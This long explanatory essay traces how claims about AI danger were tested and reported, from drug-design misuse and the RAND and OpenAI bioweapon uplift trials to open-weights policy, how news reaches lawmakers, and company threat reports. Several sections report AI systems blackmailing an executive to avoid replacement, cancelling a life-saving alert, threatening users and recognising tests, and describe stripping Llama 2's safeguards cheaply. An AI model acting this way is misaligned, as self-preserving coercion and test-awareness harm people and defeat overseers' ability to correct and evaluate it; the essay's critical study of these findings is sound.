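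Developers mostly stopped withholding models after GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) recounts that they tested their models before launch, added safeguards and then released them, and that Anthropic did not limit a leading model to approved organisations until Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The article still repeats the 2019 headline, stating in its opening that OpenAI "declared" GPT-2 too dangerous to release.

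### Toxic molecules that nobody made

In the next episode, organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-design software. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company's researchers asked their program for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues published a short commentary on the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

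The team didn't make or test any of the molecules. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, a post on co-author Sean Ekins's website, the team calls the work "incredibly preliminary" and says it didn't check whether anyone could make the new molecules. It did regard the reappearance of known weapons as a sign that the program's proposals weren't nonsense. That inference is reasonable for the known weapons, but it doesn't show how many of the other molecules are toxic, or even stable.

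Some headlines left this out. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) made a list of candidates sound like a way to produce weapons, and its second sentence wrongly called them bioweapons. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from a co-author's university, was only slightly more guarded. In the post, Ekins attributes part of the attention to timing. The journal published early by mistake, so the team had no chance to brief reporters. The paper also appeared a few weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when people were already worried about chemical weapons.

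The team, which had never licensed the software, later briefed the White House science office. It also proposed that developers of similar tools screen users and limit what each one can generate. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such rules might be premature, because past programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theoretical possibilities into working weapons. Data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", partly because many such weapons already exist.

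Both objections concern the steps after design. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins, thought rapid design could still speed up the whole process. The 2022 exercise didn't measure whether it would, because nobody compared the program's results with what a competent chemist could find without it.

### Two open letters and an imaginary drone

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought AI to a mass audience, but the biggest stories about AI danger in 2023 contained no new test results. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk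 of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

The *New York Times* reported the second letter under an accurate headline about industry leaders warning of a "risk of extinction". A letter like this is evidence of what informed people believe, and it was news that company heads would say this about their own products. But the letter included no probability or mechanism, so readers could not check the claim. The letters had no visible effect on access to models. No leading developer announced a pause, and Musk launched an AI company that July.

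Two days after the extinction statement, a story spread that did seem to be based on a test. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who ran AI testing for the US Air Force, had told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that when its operator kept forbidding strikes, the drone "killed" the operator. When it was told not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, included his account in its online write-up, and outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a military simulation.

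The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and was describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Society corrected its write-up on 2 June. No drone or model had been tested. Reporters had relied on a summary of a talk by a senior officer, which is a better source than most, but they could have asked the Air Force for the test report before publishing.

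There is more evidence for the idea behind Hamilton's story than for the story itself. AI researchers already knew that a system trained to maximise a score may do so in ways its designers didn't want. In 2016 OpenAI described a boat-racing program that went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. In 2025 Anthropic did run simulations in which language models faced replacement, and many of them blackmailed a fictional executive. In the most extreme scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. Anthropic stressed that it had contrived the scenarios to leave the models few other options. These results make Hamilton's scenario more plausible than it seemed in 2023, but they concern chatbots in fictional offices, and nobody has shown that a military drone would behave this way.

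### The first biology trials

By mid-2023 some researchers and company leaders were warning that chatbots might help terrorists make biological weapons. Most of the public evidence was alarming answers that testers had got from chatbots. These answers meant little if a search engine gave the same ones, so two trials published in January 2024 were designed to measure uplift, which is how much a model helps beyond what people can already find online.

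The first came from RAND, a US research organisation. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 12 teams of three researchers who played attackers. Three teams worked on each of four scenarios. One had only the internet, another had the internet and a language model, and the third had the internet and a different language model. Teams were assigned at random. They had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Four biologists and four security specialists then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

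Each plan got one mark for biology and another for operations. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is lower than an ordinary average when a plan is strong in one area and very weak in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gave it an overall score of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of about 2.9.

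The teams with a model produced slightly worse plans, averaging 3.30 against 3.52 for the teams without one. The *p*-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 64 per cent of the time. No plan was good enough to use. Several teams complained that one model refused so many questions that they went back to Google.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but their data support a weaker conclusion. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 on a score of 3.5 would be worth knowing about, and a trial with only four unaided teams could easily miss it. The make-up of a team seemed to matter more than its tools. An extra team of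 people skilled at jailbreaks got the highest score, 5.24, but mainly by carefully reading published papers, and fewer experts had marked their plan.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger and quicker trial that OpenAI ran with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists in that half got a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Each person worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks. Experts who didn't know who had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

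| | Biologists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness with GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The more comparisons a study makes, the more likely it is to find a "significant" difference by luck. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5 per cent threshold is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, and correcting for all of them would lower the threshold to 0.1 per cent. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction.

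Critics focused on this, as Walsh (2024) recounted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their criticism had merit because the correction protects against false alarms, while missing a real danger is the greater concern in a safety test, as OpenAI acknowledged. OpenAI's phrase "at most a mild uplift" describes the averages reasonably well, but it's less reliable as an upper limit because a study of 100 people could detect only very large effects.

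Walsh also thought both trials might overstate the danger, since writing down a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. OpenAI's staff had been surprised by how much dangerous material they could already find with a quick search, and took the rarity of bioterrorism as a sign that laboratory access and skill are harder to obtain than information. RAND's historical figures fit that view. In one database, 36 of the 209,706 terrorist attacks used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths was zero.

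### Who heard about the null results

RAND had published an interim report in October 2023, before it had results. The summary, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, warned that models could generate "concerning text" but left the practical effect to future research. The *Guardian* covered the report under the headline "AI chatbots could help plan bioweapon attacks, report finds". Three months later the same project measured the effect and found none. Few newspapers make a habit of spreading corrections, but a reader who had passed on the earlier claims in a newsletter thought it important to do so in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

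The press gave the null results some coverage. Bloomberg reported in its headline on the OpenAI trial that GPT-4 posed little risk of helping to create bioweapons. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* gave the finding accurately, but only in the text. Without a count of stories, we can't tell how much less attention the final RAND report got than the interim one. A few headlines are weak evidence, though they fit what researchers know about news values.

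Some researchers at RAND were still worried after its result. In RAND's *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, two of them and three researchers from Johns Hopkins urged governments to move faster on testing and on deciding which risks deserve most attention. This was consistent with the earlier result, because Mouton and colleagues had tested two models from one summer and had warned that later ones might differ.

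### What later trials found

Later models gave different results, at least on benchmarks. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, worked with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities on a study of people without biology training. Participants with AI consistently outperformed those who had only internet search, and they beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The models' refusals did little to keep participants from the information, whereas refusals in RAND's trial had sent people back to Google.

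In laboratory work, however, the trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier found no significant effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, sets a demanding standard for such trials, under which AI gives "real uplift" when it makes an unskilled person competent at a complex technical task in practice. Neither of the January 2024 trials could have shown such uplift, because no participants used any equipment.

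The 2024 results were probably accurate for 2023 models, but they no longer reflect the knowledge available from current ones. The physical work still seems to be the main obstacle for novices. Developers have tightened safeguards without waiting for certainty about the risk. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 to the public with stricter safeguards against biological misuse, including extra filters, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent that July.

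### The marginal-risk argument

A developer's filters work only while the developer runs the model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. That July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Simon Lermen and colleagues then trained away the safeguards of Llama 2's largest chat version for less than $200. From then on, the dispute about access was largely over whether governments should let developers publish weights at all.

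The most influential case for patience was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They set out six steps for anyone who claims that open models are dangerous: name the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to published studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most studies skipped some, and that there was too little evidence to tell how much risk open models add. Many people took this as a reason not to restrict open weights, an argument that rests on four premises.

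If only added risk counts, a model that writes a phishing template matters little when criminals can already find one online. This reasoning is hard to dispute for a single release, but it needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a given year, because each release changes what is already available. Suppose an attack succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and each of ten successive open models raises that rate by 2 percentage points. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor will approve all ten, although the rate will have tripled to 30 per cent. The RAND and OpenAI studies had a fixed baseline because their control groups used the internet without a language model.

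Most of the literature in early 2024 had not shown that open models added much risk, but Kapoor and colleagues judged that open image models had already added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people. For biology and cyberattacks, the objection is that weak studies can miss a real effect, as the width of RAND's confidence interval shows. Evidence of actual misuse also tends to arrive after release, when it's too late to withdraw the weights.

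**Other defences can cope.** A phishing email still has to get past a spam filter, and someone who designs a pathogen still has to obtain the genetic material. AI also helps defenders, for instance by finding software flaws for them to fix. This premise is stronger for some defences than for others. Clark's newsletter describes a test from October 2023 in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for hazardous genetic sequences, and nearly all the suppliers they tried failed to stop the orders. Suppliers can improve their screening, but policymakers who rely on it should first check that it works.

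**Open models have benefits that restrictions would remove.** Outside researchers can examine them, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to a technology company, and a handful of firms make fewer of the decisions about acceptable use. Few critics deny these benefits. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, accepted most of them but argued that the risks of opening some future models could outweigh the benefits, and that developers could achieve many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving researchers special access.

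The two sides disagree most about who should bear the burden of proof. Someone who can reverse a mistake can wait for evidence of harm, but a developer can't take back published weights. That favours caution with the most capable models. Clark's cost figures weaken the case for withholding them, because if a model becomes 200 times cheaper to train in five years, withholding it achieves little beyond a delay. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it, so its length and the state of the defences matter more than either side's slogans.

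### Washington waits, and Llama turns up in China

In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to study the risks and benefits of open weights. The agency asked for public comments, and OpenAI (2024), one of the respondents, wrote that there are many paths to safe and beneficial AI.

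The NTIA's July 2024 report adopted the marginal-risk test. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on the capabilities and risks of open models, compare it with thresholds, and be ready to act if the risks grew. Developers continued to publish weights. The decision was sensible given the evidence available, provided that someone then did the monitoring.

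On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had developed an AI model for military use "on back of Meta's Llama". Six researchers, some from institutions under the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had published a paper that June about ChatBIT, a tool they built by adapting an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions on military subjects. They suggested that it could help with intelligence work and decisions in the field. Reuters noted that they didn't explain how they had measured its performance, and that it was unclear whether anyone had put it into service.

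Meta's licence forbade military use, and the company called this use unauthorised. It also played down the story, describing the Llama model as outdated and pointing to China's own vast spending on AI. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, said the team had trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount for a language model, and questioned what it had achieved. Three days after the story, Meta announced that it would let US defence agencies and their contractors use Llama. Reports that China was already using Llama may have strengthened the case for this, but the timing alone doesn't show that the story caused the decision.

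The Reuters headline was accurate, and the article gave the main caveats. The case is weak evidence of a dangerous capability, since ChatBIT's makers could have started from comparable open models that Chinese companies such as Alibaba had already released. It is still strong evidence about control, because Meta prohibited military use but had no way to enforce the rule, as critics of open weights had always said.

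Later decisions mostly favoured openness. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule. A few days after the rule came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which rivalled the best American models in mathematics and programming, and the question of whether the United States should keep its open models from China began to seem outdated.

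OpenAI changed course as well. Willison (2025) quotes its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announcing plans for the company's first open language model since GPT-2, in response to demand from businesses that wanted to run and adapt models themselves. Before releasing the model that August as gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then tested them, which it hadn't done in 2019. The copies stayed below its threshold for high risk and added little to what other developers' open models could already do. The comparison with other open models is the marginal-risk test, and the baseline was much higher than it had been for GPT-2.

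## How news about AI reaches lawmakers

Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, but the timing alone can't show that the story influenced the decision. The same problem arises whenever officials act soon after a big news story. They may have read it, heard about it from a worried voter or a lobbyist, or learned of the matter from a company weeks earlier.

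### Four routes and the evidence for each

Some officials read or watch the news themselves. Voters also see it, become concerned and pressure their representatives. Advocacy groups and companies take stories to officials, usually with a proposal. Companies and government agencies also brief officials privately, as Amazon did with a warning in 2026, and the press may find out later or not at all. These briefings can lead to decisions that look like responses to news coverage.

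News of a single event can reach lawmakers by several routes. For instance, members of Congress who took up Anthropic's 2025 report of an AI-run espionage campaign could have learned of it from the company, the press or both. A researcher would need different evidence for each route.

| Route | Good evidence | What can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Officials follow the news | Officials who happened to see a story act differently from similar officials who didn't | An official cites a story to defend a decision already made |
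| Voters react and officials respond | Concern rises after coverage, and officials then move most where it rose most | Voters and officials react separately to the same event |
| Advocates and companies carry stories | Officials whom advocates contacted at random act differently from the rest | Advocates contact officials who already agree with them |
| Companies and agencies brief privately | Dated records show a briefing before any coverage, and the decision reflects details that only the briefing contained | Officials had decided before the briefing |

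Officials' accounts of what influenced them are weaker evidence than any of these. A politician may prefer to credit voters' concerns over a lobbyist's visit, and may not remember which came first.

### Agendas, windows and focusing events

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people and politicians think about. The idea became well known through Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw (1972), who asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, about the main issues in the 1968 presidential election. Their answers closely matched the issues the news media had emphasised. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the press influences which issues people think about more than it influences their opinions. A month of stories about AI-run cyberattacks might therefore move cybersecurity up a legislator's list of priorities without persuading them that AI developers need a licence.

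A match between media coverage and public concern doesn't show which came first. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites later Swedish research that followed both over time. Issues that got more coverage tended to become more important to the public, but the research found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda. The paper also cites a sceptical view from the United States, where people can choose among so many outlets that there may no longer be one national agenda to set.

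An issue can hold people's attention for years without leading to a law. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Officials have to see something as a problem, somebody has to have a workable proposal, and the political mood has to allow it. These three conditions develop separately, and Kingdon called the short periods when they coincide "policy windows". The people who benefit are often "policy entrepreneurs", who have had a proposal ready for years and have been waiting for a problem to attach it to.

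Disasters can open these windows. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or potentially harmful, is concentrated in one place or community, and is one that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Congress had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990.

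AI-enabled attacks often don't fit the last part of Birkland's definition. Victims may take months to notice an intrusion, and officials may hear about it long before the public does. An alarming evaluation fits the definition even less well, since it harms nobody and happens in no particular community. Researchers can still check whether an event drew political attention by counting hearings, bills and speeches before and after it, then doing the same for subjects the event didn't affect. These counts wouldn't show whether the news or a private briefing drew the attention.

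### An experiment in legislators' inboxes

The most direct test of how legislators respond to information about AI is Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions, chosen at random. Some versions told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also differed in whether they presented AI as a matter of technological competition or of ethics.

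One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers recorded whether each office clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Engagement was 34 per cent higher with stories than with the control emails, and 28 per cent higher with expert information. These are relative increases, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the control emails, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either of the other types. The two figures are too close to show that stories work better than expert information. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a later article for general readers, rounds the effect of stories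 to 30 per cent.

The ethical and economic versions worked equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more overall, as did offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma for anyone who wants to inform lawmakers, because the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most but are less likely to respond.

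Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the content of an email affects whether an office engages with it. But engagement doesn't show how a legislator will vote, and a click may have come from an assistant who never mentioned the email to the legislator. Some of the increase may also reflect a more interesting link, since the control emails offered only a think tank's website. Because the sender was a think tank rather than a newspaper, the experiment tests whether advocates can get an office's attention. It is much weaker evidence of how legislators respond to the same story on the front page.

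The Schiffs' study also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, when few legislators had dealt with AI, and the stories they describe weren't about hackers or weapons. Stories about threats might do better because they are more dramatic, or worse because legislators have already heard so many.

A story that gets lawmakers' attention may still fail to persuade them. *When tried and true advocacy strategies backfire* (2021) tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators and found that stories could reduce support for it. This is compatible with the Schiffs' result, because they measured interest rather than agreement.

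### What tweets show about voters and lawmakers

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) studied the influence of voters by comparing about five million public Twitter messages about AI with those that members of Congress posted between 2017 and the start of 2021. He classified the messages by whether they discussed AI's economic, geopolitical or ethical side, then tested whether changes in the public's messages came before changes in Congress's.

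One of his methods, vector autoregression, predicts each group's attention from its own past attention and the other group's. With one time lag, the equation for Congress is *C*ₜ = *a* + *bC*ₜ₋₁ + *cP*ₜ₋₁ + error, where *C* is attention in Congress, *P* is attention among the public and *t* is the period. If *c* is clearly above zero, earlier public attention helps predict what Congress will discuss next, after allowing for what Congress was already discussing.

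Schiff found that public attention to AI led attention in Congress. When he separated the messages by subject, however, only public discussion of the economy had an influence. Public discussion of AI ethics didn't lead Congress to discuss it more. A public outcry about a particular harm may therefore not make legislators see AI the same way.

"Lead" here only means posting about a topic earlier. If a newspaper reports mass layoffs on Monday, the public may post about them that evening and a senator's staff on Wednesday. The public will appear to lead the senator even if the staff got the story from the newspaper. People who post about AI on Twitter also aren't typical voters.

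*Bottom Up?* (2026), by Andreu Casas and colleagues, examines whose attention to policy issues state legislators follow. The researchers collected more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 by state legislators, members of Congress, news outlets and the public, and trained a program to identify the policy issue in each one. State legislators responded consistently to Congress and to people in their own states, and moderately to regional media.

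National outlets such as CNN and Fox News had no substantial effect on state legislators' priorities, and neither did the president, according to *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre behind the study. Legislators were most responsive to people who supported a party and followed state politics closely.

National news may still influence legislators indirectly. A CNN report might worry voters in Ohio, who then write to their state representative, and the study may count this as the voters' influence. The results also cover policy issues in general rather than AI specifically. Legislators may have fewer other sources on an unfamiliar subject such as AI and rely more on the news, but this study can't show whether they do.

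### Who carries the argument

Opinion pages let advocates reach officials and the public at the same time. Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion articles that mentioned AI. They found 318, of which 74 were mainly about AI. Three researchers read these and recorded whether the main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk.

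Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people in business 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Academics and business people wrote the other four together. Eleven articles centred on long-term risks, such as human extinction. Politicians and computer scientists wrote none of these, and a single mathematician wrote four of them. The number of articles rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and those about short-term risks increased the most.

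The Swedish result is notable because parties there have traditionally led public opinion. Bruinsma and colleagues cite earlier research in which Swedish voters followed their parties' views on computers and robots. But knowing who argued publicly in opinion articles doesn't tell us who influenced policy. Politicians have other ways to be heard, editors choose which articles to print, and the European Union was writing the most important AI law at the time.

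*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed 129 US state legislative offices and studied how AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Advocates won support from both parties partly by bringing in academics, because both parties trusted experts, and partly by presenting AI as an issue in a policy area where the parties weren't already fighting. The paper calls this second tactic "subsystem shopping". For example, facial recognition could be presented as a matter of policing, privacy or consumer protection, and the choice affects which legislators object.

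This became harder as lobbying became more organised and AI became tied to existing party disputes. Only about 2 per cent of the offices invited to the survey took part, and the case studies cover only laws that passed, so they can't show how often the same tactics failed. They do suggest that someone has already interpreted a news story by the time it reaches a legislature. Advocates can use the same report of an AI-enabled attack to argue for tighter control of models or for more spending on defence.

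Written comments on federal regulation leave a much better record. Federal agencies usually have to invite comments on a proposed rule and consider them before issuing the final version. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. The comments contained 26,540 citations, about 13 per cent of them to news outlets and 20 per cent to research. The analysis excluded articles attached to the comments, so officials probably received more news than the 13 per cent figure suggests.

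In comments of the same length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. This suggests that companies don't use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. But companies can also lobby, testify and talk to the press, so citing fewer sources doesn't mean they have little influence. Tran and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of any citation, partly because many of the proposals hadn't yet led to rules.

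Commenters also often cited their own work. Of these self-citations, 55 per cent came from 38 commenters, which included companies, universities, trade bodies and civil society groups.

### Private briefings and changed minds

Private briefings are the hardest route to study, because outsiders seldom know who attended or what they heard. Adam Zelizer avoided this problem by working with a state legislature in the American South. In Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes giving randomly chosen legislators information about a bill and observing whether their positions changed. The same research programme includes work on legislators who joined a new committee partway through a term. Colleagues who usually sponsored bills with them became more likely to vote as they did on that committee's subjects. If the same happens with AI, a company that briefs a few well-placed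 members could influence many others it never met.

There is better evidence on whether officials change their views when they receive expert information. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, presented state and local policymakers with established findings on three policy debates, some of which suited Republicans better and some Democrats. Lee compared policymakers who had seen the evidence with those who hadn't, and compared the same people's answers before and after seeing it. Those who saw the evidence moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards it, whether or not it suited their side.

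Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got nearly identical results. This confirms his calculations but doesn't test the finding on new officials.

A newer experiment did involve other officials and compared strong evidence with weak. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes how 232 elected local officials read about two of four policies, including rent control and cash assistance. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, while weak evidence barely changed it. For cash assistance, the weak evidence was a local news story about one small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

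Together with the Schiffs' results, this suggests that a news story can get an official's attention but is less likely than good research to change the official's mind. The conclusion is tentative because the studies covered different officials and subjects. Officials who answer a researcher's survey may also be unusually willing to listen. Lee used findings that experts already agreed on, whereas AI experts often disagree and a test result can be out of date within months.

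Levine (2022) reports a survey in which 73.5 per cent of US local policymakers had had no contact with local researchers in the previous year. Better information also doesn't remove party differences. In *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found that officials knew more facts about politics than the public did but were just as divided by party over what the facts were.

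### How much evidence policy should require

Even if officials respond to good evidence, they must decide how much of it to require before they act. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a strict position in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and called for regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should require stronger evidence of risk for policies that commit them to more. They called for research on marginal risk and a plan for which policies to adopt under which conditions.

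Bommasani and colleagues developed the case in a 2025 article in *Science*, where they also considered how policy could produce better evidence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani proposed that a leading AI research conference help experts establish what they agree on. He also co-led the writing of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) for Governor Newsom, which recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices.

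Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, responded to the 2024 article and to politicians and investors who had made similar demands. They argue that the available evidence is biased, though they don't object to evidence itself, because companies decide what to disclose and some harms are much easier to measure than others. Microsoft, for example, never published a full account of what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch.

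They add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also point out that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI or technology companies that the article didn't list. This is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but it doesn't show that the article's argument was wrong. Tran and colleagues see a conflict between companies' calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence the companies cite, though that alone doesn't show that the companies want to delay regulation.

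Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to label nutrients is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine and the United States one.

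A ban may need stronger evidence of danger than a reporting rule does. If a rule costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss *L* if it is, the rule is worth having when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*, where *p* is the probability that the danger is real. A ban that costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 50 is justified only if the danger is more than 20 per cent likely. For a reporting rule that costs 0.1 and would prevent a loss of 5 by revealing problems early, the danger need only be more than 2 per cent likely.

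The risks of advanced AI and the costs of process rules are both hard to quantify. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI mean little, because there are no past cases to check them against. Process rules can also cost more than their supporters expect. Casper and colleagues call the cost of some unnecessary paperwork negligible next to the risks, but they estimate neither the cost nor the risks. Their better answer to the complaint about burden is that leading developers had already promised to do much of what such rules require voluntarily.

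The two sides agree that governments need more evidence, but they differ over what to do in the meantime. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts guided the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it makes no policy recommendations.

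The kind of evidence officials accept also affects which news matters to them. Officials who insist on harm that has already happened give a confirmed attack far more weight than an evaluation, even when the evaluation provides months of warning. Those who accept evaluations depend on tests that are becoming harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

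## 2025: company threat reports and the first reported AI-run espionage campaign

Officials who want evidence of actual misuse before they act have to rely largely on companies. In 2025, reports from AI developers and from security firms, which collect samples of malicious software, became a main source of news about AI threats. Most of these companies sell AI models or protection against attacks, so reporters often had to judge claims from sources that stood to gain from news coverage and held nearly all the evidence.

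### A blackmail test in a made-up office

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a long document describing how the company had tested it. In one test, which Willison quotes, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and was instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It received emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the switch was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 per cent of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

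The scenario left the model few other options. When it had more, the company reported, it tended to plead with managers by email.

Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" and noted that the model had no ethical options. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) also said the emails were fictional. It explained that Anthropic had put the model in a higher risk category mainly because of weapons, since readers might otherwise have thought the blackmail was the reason. The Axios headline is fair because the test did show that ability. Entrepreneur's headline, *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, turned the result into a prediction about the reader, although the article described the fictional company.

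The 84 per cent rate applies only to that scenario. To estimate the risk to a real office, one would have to multiply it by the chance that an assistant there learns that it will be replaced, knows a secret it could use, and has no better option. If one assistant in 100,000 were in that position, the risk would be below 1 in 100,000 even at Anthropic's rate. Nobody has measured how often this happens, though it becomes more likely as companies give models access to their email.

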